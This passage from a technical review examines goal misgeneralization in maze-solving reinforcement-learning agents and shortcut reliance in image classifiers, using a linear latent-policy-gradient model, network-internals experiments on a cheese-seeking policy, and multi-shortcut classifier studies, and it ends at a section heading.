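Brown and Young also built a model, called *latent policy gradients*, that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. It leaves out the mazes and the network's 4.8 million weights, and simulates how training would change only ten numbers.

The model describes each object by a list φ of ten zeros and ones, one for each colour and shape. A red diamond has a one for red, a one for diamond and zeros elsewhere. The value of an object is

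v = φ · Sw,

where w holds the ten numbers that training changes and S is a 10-by-10 table called the saliency matrix. Values are linear in the features, so a red diamond is worth whatever red contributes added to whatever diamond contributes. The matrix S determines how quickly training changes the value of each feature, and how far training on one feature also changes the value of another.

If the maze contains a single object of value v, the simulated agent reaches it with probability

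Π = e^v / (1 + e^v),

and otherwise does nothing. Training on a goal changes w in small steps to increase Π + τh(Π). Here h is the entropy of the choice, which is highest when the agent is undecided, and τ is the weight on it. The direction and size of each step come from the gradient

(1 − τv) × Π(1 − Π) × Sᵀφ,

where φ now describes the goal and Sᵀ is S with its rows and columns exchanged. The first factor reaches zero when the goal's value is 1/τ, so training stops there. The fitted τ is 0.698, which puts the final value at 1.43 and, by our arithmetic, the probability of reaching the goal at 81%.

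Every step points in the same direction, Sᵀφ. The result of a whole training stage therefore has a simple formula. If w₀ is the starting point, training ends at

w = w₀ + [(1/τ − φ · Sw₀) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] × Sᵀφ.

The settings of w that give the goal a value of 1/τ form a flat surface, and training projects w onto it, moving w to the nearest point. A second stage projects w again, starting from where the first stage ended. The formula does not reset the values that the agent learned earlier.

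To get the effect on some other object x, let K(x, g) be the sum of the four entries in the table SSᵀ that link a feature of x to a feature of the goal g. Multiplying out the projection formula gives

new value of x = old value of x + (1/τ − old value of g) × K(x, g) / K(g, g).

The middle factor is the amount by which the goal's value falls short of its target. All features share this shortfall. Brown and Young note the resemblance to the Rescorla-Wagner rule, in which all cues share one error. An agent that already values red has a smaller shortfall when it meets a red cross, so it learns less about crosses.

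### Red diamonds, then blue diamonds

Brown and Young publish the fitted SSᵀ, so readers can work out the model's predictions by hand. We calculated the numbers in the following examples ourselves, with initial weights set to zero and values in units of 1/τ, so a goal has a value of 1 at the end of its training stage.

Suppose an agent trains on a red diamond. The entry for red with itself is 4.516, the entry for diamond with itself is 3.500, and the entry linking red and diamond is 0.352 and counts twice, so K(g, g) is 8.720. For a red plus, the four entries are 4.516 for the shared red, 0.352 for red with diamond, 0.587 for plus with red and 0.903 for plus with diamond. They add up to 6.358, so the red plus gets a value of 6.358/8.720 = 0.73. A blue diamond gets 0.42 by the same method, so the agent should prefer the red plus, which shares the goal's colour.

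After training on a red cross, the preference reverses. A blue cross scores 0.63 and a red plus 0.29, because the entry for cross with itself is 8.882, nearly twice the entry for red. These predictions match the preferences of the real agents trained on red diamonds and red crosses.

Suppose the designer notices that the red-diamond agent follows red, then trains it further on a blue diamond. The blue diamond starts this stage with a value of 0.42, so the shortfall is 0.58.

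| Test object | After red diamonds | After red, then blue diamonds | After blue diamonds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black diamond | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Red plus | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| Blue plus | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.73 |

The extra training strengthens the preference for diamonds, and the black diamond rises from 0.59 to 0.94. But the red plus also rises slightly, from 0.73 to 0.81, because the model treats pluses and diamonds as somewhat alike. Red's own contribution hardly changes, going from 0.56 to 0.55.

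In a choice test, the agent should prefer the red plus to the black diamond before the second stage and the black diamond afterwards. The retraining would only have added a stronger preference for diamonds, but the designer could easily conclude that the agent no longer follows red. If the maze contained a red plus and a blue plus, the agent should still choose the red one.

The model also reproduces the effect of training order. The cross shape contributes 0.67 to an object's value when an agent trains only on a red cross. It contributes 0.58 when a red diamond follows the red cross, but only 0.25 when the red diamond comes first.

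Starting from zero simplifies the arithmetic, but Brown and Young's fitted model sets each of the ten numbers to −0.372 before training, so the simulated agent begins with a slight tendency to ignore everything. From there, the first stage leaves the red plus at 0.34 and the blue diamond at −0.17. The order is the same as when starting from zero, and the second stage still raises the red plus, to 0.50.

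### How well the model predicts

The model has 57 adjustable parameters: 55 entries of S, plus τ and the common starting value. All 298 agents share them, so differences between the agents' predicted choices can come only from their training. Brown and Young measured the model's error as the average divergence between the predicted and observed rates of choosing one object, the other or neither, with zero meaning a perfect match.

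They compared it with several alternatives. One treats both stages as if they had happened at once, and another uses only the last stage. In a third, training on one feature cannot affect the value of another, and a fourth adds values for combinations of features.

| Model | Fit to all agents | Fit on one stage, tested on two | Fit without distractors, tested with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
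| Both stages at once | 0.153 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Combinations of features | 0.161 | 0.201 | 0.165 |
| No effect between features | 0.177 | 0.207 | 0.176 |
| Last stage only | 0.204 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal chance of each outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

The model that uses only the last stage does clearly worse, so the first stage matters. Ignoring the order of the stages raises the error only from 0.151 to 0.153, a smaller effect than one might expect from the examples. Brown and Young conclude that order explains a fairly small part of the variation, and that their model may not yet fully describe its effect.

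A comparison model fits each agent's feature values directly to its own test results. It has 2,980 parameters and an error of 0.125. No model with linear feature values can do better on these agents. Giving each agent a separate value for every object lowers the error to 0.092, so a small part of the agents' behaviour depends on particular combinations of colour and shape.

The model predicted which of two objects an agent preferred in 87.7% of pairs, again excluding near-ties. The figure drops to 79.0% when Brown and Young exclude the episodes in which the agent reached neither object. Excluding those episodes cannot change the model's prediction for any pair, so the drop must come from the extra pairs that now clear the 10-point threshold. In many of those pairs, the agent probably ignored both objects most of the time. The higher figure is therefore a fair measure for objects that agents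 pursue, but the model is less reliable for weak preferences.

### Why a distractor can remove a preference

In the blue-diamond example, the second stage never penalizes the agent for pursuing red things, because the maze contains none. An agent that pursues both red things and diamonds earns the full reward. By Abdel Sadek and colleagues' definition, such a maze does distinguish "red thing" from "diamond", since a policy that pursues only red things could ignore the blue diamond. But the agent being trained is not following that policy, so training in the maze doesn't teach it to stop pursuing red things.

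Adding a red plus as a distractor changes this. The agent now has three options: the goal, with value v_g; the distractor, with value v_d; and doing nothing, with value zero. It chooses the goal with probability

Π_g = e^(v_g) / (e^(v_g) + e^(v_d) + 1),

and the distractor with probability Π_d, which has e^(v_d) on top instead. Only the probability of choosing the goal enters the training objective, and its gradient is

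[1 + τ ln((1 − Π_g)/Π_g)] × Π_g × [(1 − Π_g) Sᵀφ_g − Π_d Sᵀφ_d].

The first term in the last bracket raises the value of the goal's features, as before. The important difference is the second term, which lowers the value of the distractor's features by more the more often the agent chooses the distractor.

We used the fitted τ to calculate the first step of such a stage for the agent that had trained on red diamonds. At first it would choose the red plus 50% of the time, the blue diamond 32% and neither 18%. The bracket then raises the value of the blue diamond by 5.4 and lowers that of the red plus by 5.1, in units that depend on the step size. Red's contribution also falls, and a black diamond gains value. Without the distractor, the first step would have raised the values of both the blue diamond and the red plus.

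A distractor has a different effect if it shares a feature with the current goal. Suppose the goal is a red diamond and the distractor is a red plus. Red cannot help the agent choose between them, so training favors telling them apart by shape. Training still reinforces following red somewhat, because going to either object brings more reward on average than doing nothing. A distractor therefore discourages following a cue only if the goal lacks that cue. To train an agent not to follow red, the designer needs to place unrewarded red objects alongside goals that are not red.

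Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents trained without distractors, but its error on agents trained with them was 0.154, about the same as its overall error. This supports the idea that the same feature values and saliencies govern both kinds of training. It is less direct evidence about distractors that share a colour with an old goal, because the figure averages over all kinds of distractors.

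The distinction matters for any attempt to randomize a cue. In the first section's example, moving the cheese penalized a corner-seeking mouse because the corner was still there but now empty. Recolouring the only object in a maze doesn't penalize an agent that seeks the old colour, because nothing of that colour is left to lead it away from the object. The designer can penalize that agent by leaving something else of the old colour in the maze.

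### Shape in these mazes, colour in others

Brown and Young's agents usually favoured shape, whereas most of the yellow-line agents chose a yellow gem over a red line. Brown and Young attribute the shape preference to their use of a convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters, and cite earlier findings that such networks sort objects by shape more than by colour.

This can't be the whole explanation, because Langosco and colleagues and Ramanauskas and Şimşek also used convolutional networks. Scimeca and colleagues tested three kinds of image classifier, one of them convolutional. The convolutional one also preferred colour to shape, though less exclusively than the other two, and its preference varied little over ten random initializations. The experiments differ in several other ways, any of which could matter.

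| | Ramanauskas and Şimşek | Brown and Young | Scimeca and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | IMPALA, a deeper convolutional network | Three convolutional layers | Three kinds, one convolutional |
| Image size in pixels | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 64 × 64 |
| Colours in training | Yellow in the main tests | Black, red, blue | White, red, green, blue |
| Shapes in training | Line | Cross, plus, diamond, ring | Simple figures such as squares and ellipses |
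| Background | Textured or black | Maze with black walls | Black |

The most obvious difference between Brown and Young's mazes and the original yellow-line maze is resolution. Each square in Brown and Young's mazes is 16 pixels wide. In the original, a square could be only 2 pixels wide and the line often vanished, so a network could not learn much about its shape. But low resolution does not explain the colour preference in the simplified yellow-line maze, where a square is about 13 pixels wide and most agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

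The way the objects are drawn may have made shape unusually easy to learn in Brown and Young's mazes. A cross always has the same size and orientation. The network's first filters move across the image in steps of 4 pixels, which divide evenly into the 16-pixel squares, so a cross lines up with the filters in the same way in every square. In Scimeca and colleagues' drawings, an object could be in any of 1,024 positions, and a shape did not always line up with the filters in the same way, which made it harder for a network to recognize.

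Colour encoding can also affect which object an agent chooses. Some yellow-line agents probably chose the gem because they used only the green channel and could not see the red line, so their choice is weak evidence about the role of shape. Each of Brown and Young's objects fills at most one channel. The floor also affects what an agent can see in each channel. On a white floor, for example, red, blue and black objects would all appear as dark outlines in the green channel, so an agent could find every training goal by its outline.

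The choice of features also affects the average. Black makes colour look weaker because it accounts for a third of the training goals and is almost useless as a cue in a maze with black walls. Black does not explain the whole effect, however, because red and blue, with fitted strengths of 4.5 and 4.8, are also weaker than the ring and the plus (6.1 each) and the cross (8.9). Among the training shapes, only the diamond, at 3.5, is weaker than red and blue. An experimenter who had trained agents only on red and blue diamonds would probably have reported a preference for colour.

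So these results are compatible, but they give no general rule for whether an agent will follow colour or shape once position is useless. Langosco and colleagues suggested that a different inductive bias, or built-in tendency of the network, might be one way to get agents to follow shape. To test whether the network explains the difference, an experimenter could train Brown and Young's network on the yellow line and the IMPALA network on Brown and Young's crosses and diamonds, without changing the images.

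### One seed per agent and one colour per stage

Brown and Young trained each agent with a single random seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that changing the seed alone could reverse an agent's preference, so the behaviour of any one of the 298 agents may be partly luck. The averages are more reliable because every feature appears in many different training histories, and Brown and Young point out that these repetitions partly serve as extra seeds. Repeating the training with other seeds would still help to check individual results, such as the red-diamond agent's preference for red.

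All the agents also used the same network design and learning algorithm, and none trained in more than two stages. Brown and Young mention that much longer training might weaken the influence of salience and old preferences.

The experiments lack two comparisons directly relevant to proxy substitution. The goal's position was random in every stage, so no group of agents learned to rely on position first. The goal also kept one colour throughout each stage, so no agent trained on a mixture of colours, which a designer would use to randomize colour.

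The model does give a prediction for mixed colours. If an agent starts from zero and trains on red and blue diamonds in alternation, both must end with a value of 1. We calculate that a black diamond then scores 0.84 and a red plus 0.62. Mixing the colours should therefore weaken the preference for red, which was 0.73 after training on red diamonds alone. Training on the two colours in succession instead raised it to 0.81. The red plus still keeps most of its value when the colours are mixed, because going to anything red is never a mistake in a maze with only one object.

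## Evidence from inside a maze-solving network

Choice tests record where an agent goes, but networks that rely on different combinations of cues can make the same choice. So in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the network of one cheese-seeking mouse. Langosco and colleagues had trained this mouse for their series on region size, always placing the cheese within the top-right 5 by 5 squares of the maze. When the cheese could be anywhere, the mouse went to it in some mazes and headed for the top-right corner in others. Its network has 3.5 million parameters and no memory, and receives a picture of the whole maze at every step.

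### Decision squares

These mazes have no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares. In many mazes, the routes from the start to the cheese and to the corner overlap at first, then split at what Mini and colleagues call the *decision square*. A maze with the cheese on the way to the corner has no decision square, so the mouse's route in it gives little evidence of what it is following.

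The researchers ran the mouse in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and cheese outside the 5 by 5 region. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A logistic regression on three distances was right 82.4% of the time on mazes held back for testing.

| Distance | Coefficient | Accuracy without this distance |
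|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top-right square, in a straight line | −1.405 | 75.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, in steps | −0.577 | 81.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, in a straight line | −0.516 | 81.7% |

All three coefficients are negative, so the mouse is more likely to reach cheese that is near the decision square or near the corner. The distance from the cheese to the corner matters most for the prediction. For example, in an earlier post also titled *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023) report that the mouse made a four-square detour to fetch cheese near the corner but, in another maze, did not make a two-square detour for cheese farther from the corner.

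Mini and colleagues conclude that the mouse pursues several goals and that the maze's layout affects which one it follows. The mouse may have goals other than the cheese and the corner, because in some mazes it goes to neither.

The straight-line distance to the cheese is the most surprising of the three predictors, because the behavior of a mouse that maximized discounted reward would depend only on the number of steps to the cheese. If straight-line distance also matters, cheese attracts the mouse more when it is close in space, even if walls make the route long.

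This is also the least secure result, because the two distances to the cheese are strongly correlated. The variance inflation factor, a standard measure of how much such correlations make a regression's coefficients less certain, was above 5 for both, and statisticians treat anything above 4 as a warning. Mini and colleagues respond that all three predictors kept the same sign over 2,000 random splits of the data, while other distance measures changed sign. But in their own table for a regression on six distances, the straight-line distance to the cheese has a coefficient of +0.523, the opposite sign from the three-distance regression, so either the table contains a misprint or the sign did change. In the discussion below their post, Turner and colleagues add that this distance did not predict the outcome in some regressions on a second batch of 10,000 mazes.

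The effect of the number of steps is better supported, because the researchers also edited mazes by hand. When they lengthened the route to the cheese but kept the straight-line distances the same, the mouse became far less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square. The mouse picks its moves partly at random, so a longer route gives it more chances to go astray. Those extra chances could lower its success rate, but they would not change which way it turns at the decision square.

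### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

A convolutional network turns the picture into successive stacks of grids. These grids are also called channels, although they no longer correspond to red, green and blue. About halfway through the mouse's network there are 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid, which together hold 32,768 numbers called activations. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese around and examined each channel. In 11 of them, the positive activations moved with the cheese.

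A channel's activations can track the cheese's location without affecting what the mouse does. To test for an effect, the researchers ran the network on one maze but replaced the activations of the 11 channels with those from another maze. If the channels matter only because they carry the cheese's location, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, and otherwise the mouse should act as if the cheese were where it is in the other maze.

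Across 200 mazes, replacing the channels' activations with those from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most probable move at the decision square in 40% of cases. A rate of 100% would be unlikely, because the same move is often right for both cheese locations. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the swap changed the move in 11% of cases. The channels therefore probably carry a little information besides the cheese's location, since otherwise that rate would be zero.

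A second measure gave a weaker result. The swap changed the move probabilities by an average of 1.26% across every open square in 30 mazes when the second maze was chosen at random, and by 0.88% when its cheese was in the same place. Swapping 11 other channels, picked at random, changed them by 0.54% and 0.60%. Mini and colleagues had expected a larger gap. Averaging over all squares may hide the effect, since the mouse has no real choice at most of them.

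### Redirecting the mouse

If the rest of the network gets the cheese's location from these channels, a false signal in them should send the mouse to the wrong place. Mini and colleagues tested this on channel 55, one of the 11, by setting the single activation corresponding to another square to a large positive value. The mouse often went towards that square and ignored the real cheese.

To measure this control, they took the direct route from the start to a target square and calculated

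P = (π₁ × π₂ × … × πₜ)^(1/t),

where πᵢ is the probability that the mouse makes the right move at step i and t is the number of steps. P is therefore a typical probability per step, which makes long and short routes comparable. In 13 by 13 mazes without cheese, P averaged 0.647 when the researchers edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. That is fairly loose control. With a constant 0.695 per step, the mouse would complete a ten-step route without a wrong move less than 3% of the time, though it can recover from wrong moves.

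Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers did not find.

The edits also worked best for squares near the route to the top-right corner. Turner and colleagues roughly estimate a success rate of 50% for targets in the top left and 14% for targets in the bottom right. When they swapped in activations from a maze with the cheese at the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top right anyway. The mouse's tendency to go to the corner thus competes with a false cheese signal, as it does with real cheese.

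Removing the cheese signal shows the corner's influence more directly. With the mouse at its starting square, the researchers recorded all 32,768 activations with and without the cheese in the maze. They then subtracted the difference, which they call the *cheese vector*, from the activations at every step of the mouse's walk. Across 100 mazes, this greatly reduced the probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square, and the mouse usually headed for the top-right region instead.

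Subtracting the vector seems to work mainly by hiding the cheese from the mouse. In several mazes, the mouse then behaved just as it did with the cheese removed, although in a few it did not. A vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same place. Adding the vector did not make the mouse more likely to go to the cheese, perhaps because it could already see the cheese clearly.

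Mini and colleagues had less success controlling the mouse's attraction to the corner. They built a *top-right vector* by comparing a maze with an altered copy in which the mouse could get farther into the top-right corner. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, and subtracting the cheese vector at the same time combined the two effects. But subtracting the top-right vector did not make the mouse less likely to go to the corner, whereas subtracting the cheese vector made it act as if the cheese were not there. The evidence for a cheese mechanism is therefore better than the evidence for a separate corner mechanism.

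### Direction channels near the output

A follow-up post, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (2023), looked at the last convolutional layer of the same network, which is much closer to the choice of a move. Many channels in this layer have a simple meaning, such as "go up" or "go right". Following these channels leads to the cheese when it is inside the 5 by 5 region, but often leads to the top-right corner when it is outside.

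In channel 121, a high total activation means "go up". The post's author selected large mazes in which this total was high. The mouse went up when the cheese was inside the training region, where the cheese was almost always up from the mouse. When the cheese was outside the region, the mouse still went up in 95% of the mazes but usually did not find the cheese. The author then modified the channel and tested the mouse in 1,000 smaller mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. It found the cheese in 52% of them, compared with 40% before. The channel contributes to the misgeneralization, but most of the failures remained after the change.

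The author hypothesizes that many components each push the network towards a particular move, and that the last layers add up these pushes. Halfway through the network, some channels encode the cheese's location even when it is far from the corner. By the last convolutional layer, the channels that indicate a direction often point towards the corner. On this account, information about the cheese's location reaches the later layers, but the pushes towards the corner outweigh it.

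### What changed with other cheese regions

Mini and colleagues repeated the regression on other mice from the series, each trained with the cheese in a top-right region between 3 and 15 squares wide. They left out the mice trained with regions 1 and 2 squares wide because these never pursued cheese outside the top-right 5 by 5 squares.

In all 13 remaining mice, cheese was less attractive when it was more steps away and when it was farther from the corner. The coefficient for distance to the corner was −1.94 for the mouse with the smallest region and −1.73 for the one with the largest, with no clear trend in between. Straight-line distance to the cheese was again a less consistent predictor, with a coefficient that was negative for nine mice, zero for three and positive for one.

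In these regressions, the effect of distance from the corner does not fade as the region grows, whereas it should fade if a wider region simply erased the corner as a cue. However, the coefficients measure only how steeply the odds fall with distance, not how often each mouse finds the cheese. The earlier behavioural tests had shown that mice trained with larger regions find it more often. The coefficients are also rough estimates from about 550 mazes per mouse, and Mini and colleagues warn against relying on their exact sizes.

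The researchers also looked at some of the other mice less formally. Subtracting the cheese vector had broadly similar effects in a range of them, and all were attracted to nearby cheese. Even the mouse trained with the 15 by 15 region, which covers many mazes entirely, sometimes went to the corner.

### A balance between the cheese and the corner

Turner and colleagues point out that going to the top right did not by itself earn this mouse its reward, so training reinforced both heading for that region and looking for the cheese.

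The network seems to have learned to pursue both the cheese and the corner, and both goals influence the mouse at the same time in the same maze. Widening the region where the cheese is placed during training may therefore change their relative strength instead of creating a new goal. In a wider region, the corner is a poorer guide to the cheese's location and the mouse has to follow the cheese over longer distances, so training would strengthen the cheese's influence relative to the corner's. That would explain why performance improved gradually with region size and why the corner still had some influence even with the widest region.

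The smallest regions may be an exception. The mice trained with regions 1 and 2 squares wide ignored distant cheese, but the mouse trained with a region 3 squares wide pursued it, so widening the region to 3 squares may have created a new pull toward cheese. Looking for cheese-tracking channels in all 15 mice could test this. If the mice trained with the narrowest regions already have such channels, wider regions only strengthen the channels' influence.

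The same 11 channels could help answer the question about colour, since the "cheese-tracking" channels might track anything yellow. An experimenter could put a blue wedge and a yellow gem into a maze and see which one the channels track. Repeating this in mice trained with narrow and wide regions would also help show whether randomization exposes an existing colour preference or increases it, because the channels can be read even when the mouse walks straight to the corner.

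All of this evidence comes from 15 mice that share a network design, a training method and a maze generator, with only one mouse for each region size. Differences between two mice may be due to the random seed, which was enough to reverse preferences in the yellow-line experiments.

The account of competing pulls may also depend on the unusual placement of the cheese. The mouse's choices can be analysed this way only because it fails in a sizeable minority of mazes. If the designer had scattered the 25 permitted cheese squares across the maze instead of grouping them in a corner, the cheese would have had as many possible positions, but no region would have predicted where it was. The mouse might then have found the cheese nearly every time, leaving no second pull to study.

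### A second goal or a mistaken map

In the discussion of the original post, one reader objected that channel 55 might encode the mouse's belief about where the cheese is rather than a motivation to seek it. Turner and colleagues replied that a motivation must be built from simple operations like this one, and that changing where the mouse believes the cheese is is one way to redirect its cheese-seeking. The distinction matters more for explaining the mouse's errors, because a mouse that walks to an empty corner may be pursuing the corner, or it may be pursuing cheese and be wrong about where it is.

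Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, found errors of this second kind in a language model, GPT-OSS-20B. They had it move through grids written out as text, with the goal marked, and trained a small classifier, called a probe, to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. The reconstructed maps were about 70% accurate, and even on the largest grids they put the agent and the goal, on average, less than two squares from their true positions.

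For each move, the researchers worked out the best action on the true grid and on the reconstructed map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were optimal on the map. They conclude that many apparent failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid, not from failing to pursue the goal.

That figure includes some matches by chance, because two moves are often equally good in a grid and a wrong move will sometimes fit an inaccurate map. Across all moves, the model's actions agreed with the true grid more often than with the single most likely map. The maps matched more moves than the true grid only when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, which also makes it easier for a move to count as optimal. Altering the activations at a single layer did not change the model's moves, so it is unclear whether the model uses the information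 the probe reads.

A mistaken map also does not obviously explain every error in that study. When the researchers put a useless key in the grid, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. They suggest the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, which would make the key a familiar kind of proxy.

The mouse's 11 channels count against the simplest version of the mistaken-map account, because their activations move to the right place when the cheese moves. But the follow-up's direction channels fit either account, since "up" could mean "towards the corner" or "towards where cheese usually is". The cheese vector is also ambiguous, because a mouse that cannot see any cheese might go to the corner expecting to find some there. The mouse may also have poor eyesight, since it receives the same 64 by 64 picture in which the yellow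 line often vanished.

One could distinguish between the accounts by reading the cheese's location from the network in the mazes where the mouse ignores the cheese. If the reading is correct, and edits confirm that the later layers use it, the mouse has registered the cheese and gone to the corner anyway. If the reading puts the cheese near the corner, the mouse is wrong about where the cheese is, and a designer would have less reason to think that the mouse had learned a second goal. Moving the cheese during training could help in both cases.

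## Experiments on image classifiers with several shortcuts

The agent experiments described so far did not measure whether an agent relies on colour more when training randomizes position than when it does not. This comparison is much easier with image classifiers, because an experimenter can add several misleading cues, or shortcuts, to a picture, randomize any subset of them during training, and test the network on every combination of right and wrong cues.

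### Cars, cows and fire hydrants

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, named the effect in which suppressing one shortcut seems to strengthen another. Each picture in their UrbanCars dataset shows a car in the centre, a background and another object on the right. The network has to distinguish urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, the background and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time. A sedan might appear in an alley with a fire hydrant, and a truck on a forest road with a cow. The mismatches occur independently, so only about 20 of the 8,000 training images show a car with both cues wrong.

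A network with standard training scored 97.6% on ordinary images. The table shows how many percentage points this network and others lost when one or both cues were wrong.

| Training method | Background wrong | Object wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| CutMix (pastes patches of one image into another) | −45.0 | −4.8 | −86.5 |
| Reweighting by background | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
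| Resampling by object | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

Reweighting and resampling use labels that identify the background or object in each image. Li and colleagues tried four such methods, giving each the labels for only one cue at a time. In all eight cases, the gap for the labelled cue narrowed, and the gap for the other cue became 1.2 to 3.9 times as wide as with standard training. When the methods had labels for both cues, both gaps narrowed.

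Other methods try to infer the shortcuts from a reference network that has trained only briefly. The results of one such method, JTT, depended on how long the reference network trained. With one pass through the data, JTT narrowed the background gap to 8.1 points but widened the object gap to 13.3. With two passes, the background gap was 23.3 points and the object gap was 5.3. An ordinary network learns the background first. After one pass, its answers matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6%, while after two passes both figures were about 71%. A method that looks for a single shortcut can therefore find a different one depending on how long the reference network has trained.

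### Was it amplification?

Li and colleagues interpret the wider gaps as increased reliance on the other shortcut. But each single-cue gap is measured on images in which the other cue is correct, so the gap would also widen if the network merely relied less on that correct cue.

We used their results for images with both cues wrong to check roughly how much the background influences each network. We compared accuracy when only the object is wrong with accuracy when the background is wrong too. The object is wrong in both cases, so it cannot help either network. With standard training, accuracy falls from 86.6% to 28.8%, a loss of 57.8 points. With resampling by object, it falls from 95.6% to 30.7%, a loss of 64.9 points. By this measure, the influence of the background grew by only about an eighth, although the background gap had almost quadrupled. In the other seven cases, making the unlabelled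 cue wrong lowered accuracy by fewer points than it did with standard training.

Accuracy is a crude measure of reliance because it cannot rise above 100%. Converting the accuracies to log-odds partly corrects for this. Reliance then increases in some cases, but by no more than about 1.4 times, so most of the widening seems to come from lost support. Accuracy with both cues wrong also rose in all eight cases, as the margin rule predicts when a designer covers one of two shortcuts.

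### A watermark on cardboard boxes

Li and colleagues also found an accidental shortcut in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Many training images in its carton class carry a Chinese watermark, often the name of a carton factory. When the researchers put a similar watermark on all the test images, the overall accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points.

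They then retrained the network's final layer on images with altered textures. This reduced the loss of accuracy on images with unfamiliar textures from 69.4 to 64.0 points, but the watermark now raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30. They suggest that the texture edits left the watermark intact or even made it more conspicuous. If so, randomizing one cue could strengthen another by making it easier to detect. But the evidence for an increase is thin, because ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so a difference of six points is three images.

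Their remedy, called Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate final layer for each kind of edit and another for unedited images. Another classifier estimates which kind of change a test image contains, and this estimate determines how the layers' outputs are weighted. The method doesn't need individual images to be labeled by shortcut, but the designer has to know which kinds of shortcut to edit. On ImageNet, a single final layer trained on all the edits together did worse than the ensemble on most measures.

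### All sixteen coverage sets

Alavi tested the linear theory on networks that classified small photographs as cats or dogs. Each picture carried four artificial shortcuts: a patch in the corner, a colour tint, a border and a faint pattern of stripes. Each shortcut matched the correct label 95% of the time in training. Four shortcuts allow 16 coverage sets, from none to all four, and Alavi trained five networks on each. Alavi then tested the networks on all 16 combinations of right and wrong shortcuts.

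With no shortcuts covered, the networks scored 99.2% on ordinary images and 0% on the worst group. With all of them covered, the worst group reached 70.9%. The animals themselves are hard to recognize in these pictures, so a network without shortcuts scores only about 73% even on ordinary images. With partial coverage, accuracy on the worst group remained low. When the colour tint was the only uncovered shortcut, the worst group scored between 20% and 27%, depending on the training method.

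As the margin rule predicts, accuracy fell where the newly covered shortcut had indicated the correct class and an uncovered one still indicated a wrong class. The average drop was 32.7 points. Of all the comparisons, 72.5% showed a statistically significant change, and 97.6% of those changes were in the predicted direction.

The theory's predictions were less accurate for groups in which all the misleading shortcuts were already covered. Covering another shortcut should not have affected these groups, but they lost 8.5 points on average, mostly when Alavi covered the last shortcut. The network had been misjudging some of the animals themselves, and the remaining shortcuts had been correcting those errors.

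Alavi also predicted the size of each change from lost support alone by subtracting the newly covered shortcut's measured effect from the network's score on each image. The predictions correlated with the observed changes at 0.85, leaving about 28% of the variation unexplained. Increased reliance could account for some of that.

### Backgrounds and watermarks on bird photographs

In another experiment, Alavi pasted photographs of birds onto land or water scenes and added a semi-transparent watermark to some of the images. The background matched the type of bird 95% of the time, and the watermark matched it 90% of the time. The network had already trained on ImageNet, unlike the cat-and-dog networks, which started from scratch.

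| Covered in training | Background flipped | Watermark flipped | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.9% | 97.3% | 66.5% |
| Background | – | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| Watermark | 86.2% | – | 85.8% |
| Both | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.2% |

Covering the background cost 3.8 points on images with a misleading watermark and raised the worst group by almost 27.

These figures can also be used to check whether the network relied more on the background after Alavi covered the watermark. Before that, flipping the watermark lowered accuracy by 2.3 points if the background was right and 25.4 if it was wrong, or about 14 on average. Afterwards, it lowered accuracy by at most 6.5 points, because the network still scored 93.5% with the watermark flipped. The same calculation for the background gives an average drop of about 19 points before the watermark was covered and at most 13.8 afterwards. By this measure,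 covering the watermark did not make the network more dependent on the background, though the network's score might still have become more sensitive to it.

### Eight shortcuts, tested one at a time

Alavi next added four more shortcuts to the cat and dog pictures and covered only the original four. Accuracy on images where only new shortcuts misled the network fell by 42.4 points on average. These images fall into 15 groups, one for each possible combination of misleading new shortcuts. Accuracy fell significantly in 11 groups and improved in none. Learning to ignore four shortcuts therefore did not teach the networks to ignore shortcuts in general.

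With this many cues, a test that flips one at a time and counts changed answers can miss every shortcut, as in the earlier example with two shortcuts. The shortcuts are redundant, meaning that the others can make up for any one of them. Suppose each of eight shortcuts adds 2 to the score for the correct answer when it is right and subtracts 2 when it is wrong, while the core feature adds 1. The score is 17 with every cue right and 13 with one shortcut flipped, so the answer stays the same. With four shortcuts flipped, the score is 1 and the network still answers correctly. It answers incorrectly only when a fifth is flipped.

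Alavi found no shortcuts in three of five runs of this one-at-a-time test. Measuring the change in the score instead revealed all eight, because a flip can move the score without changing the answer. In the example, every flip moves the score by 4. The same approach would work with agents, because a mouse's move probabilities can shift when the cheese changes colour even if the mouse still goes to the cheese.

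### Finding the next cue and randomizing it

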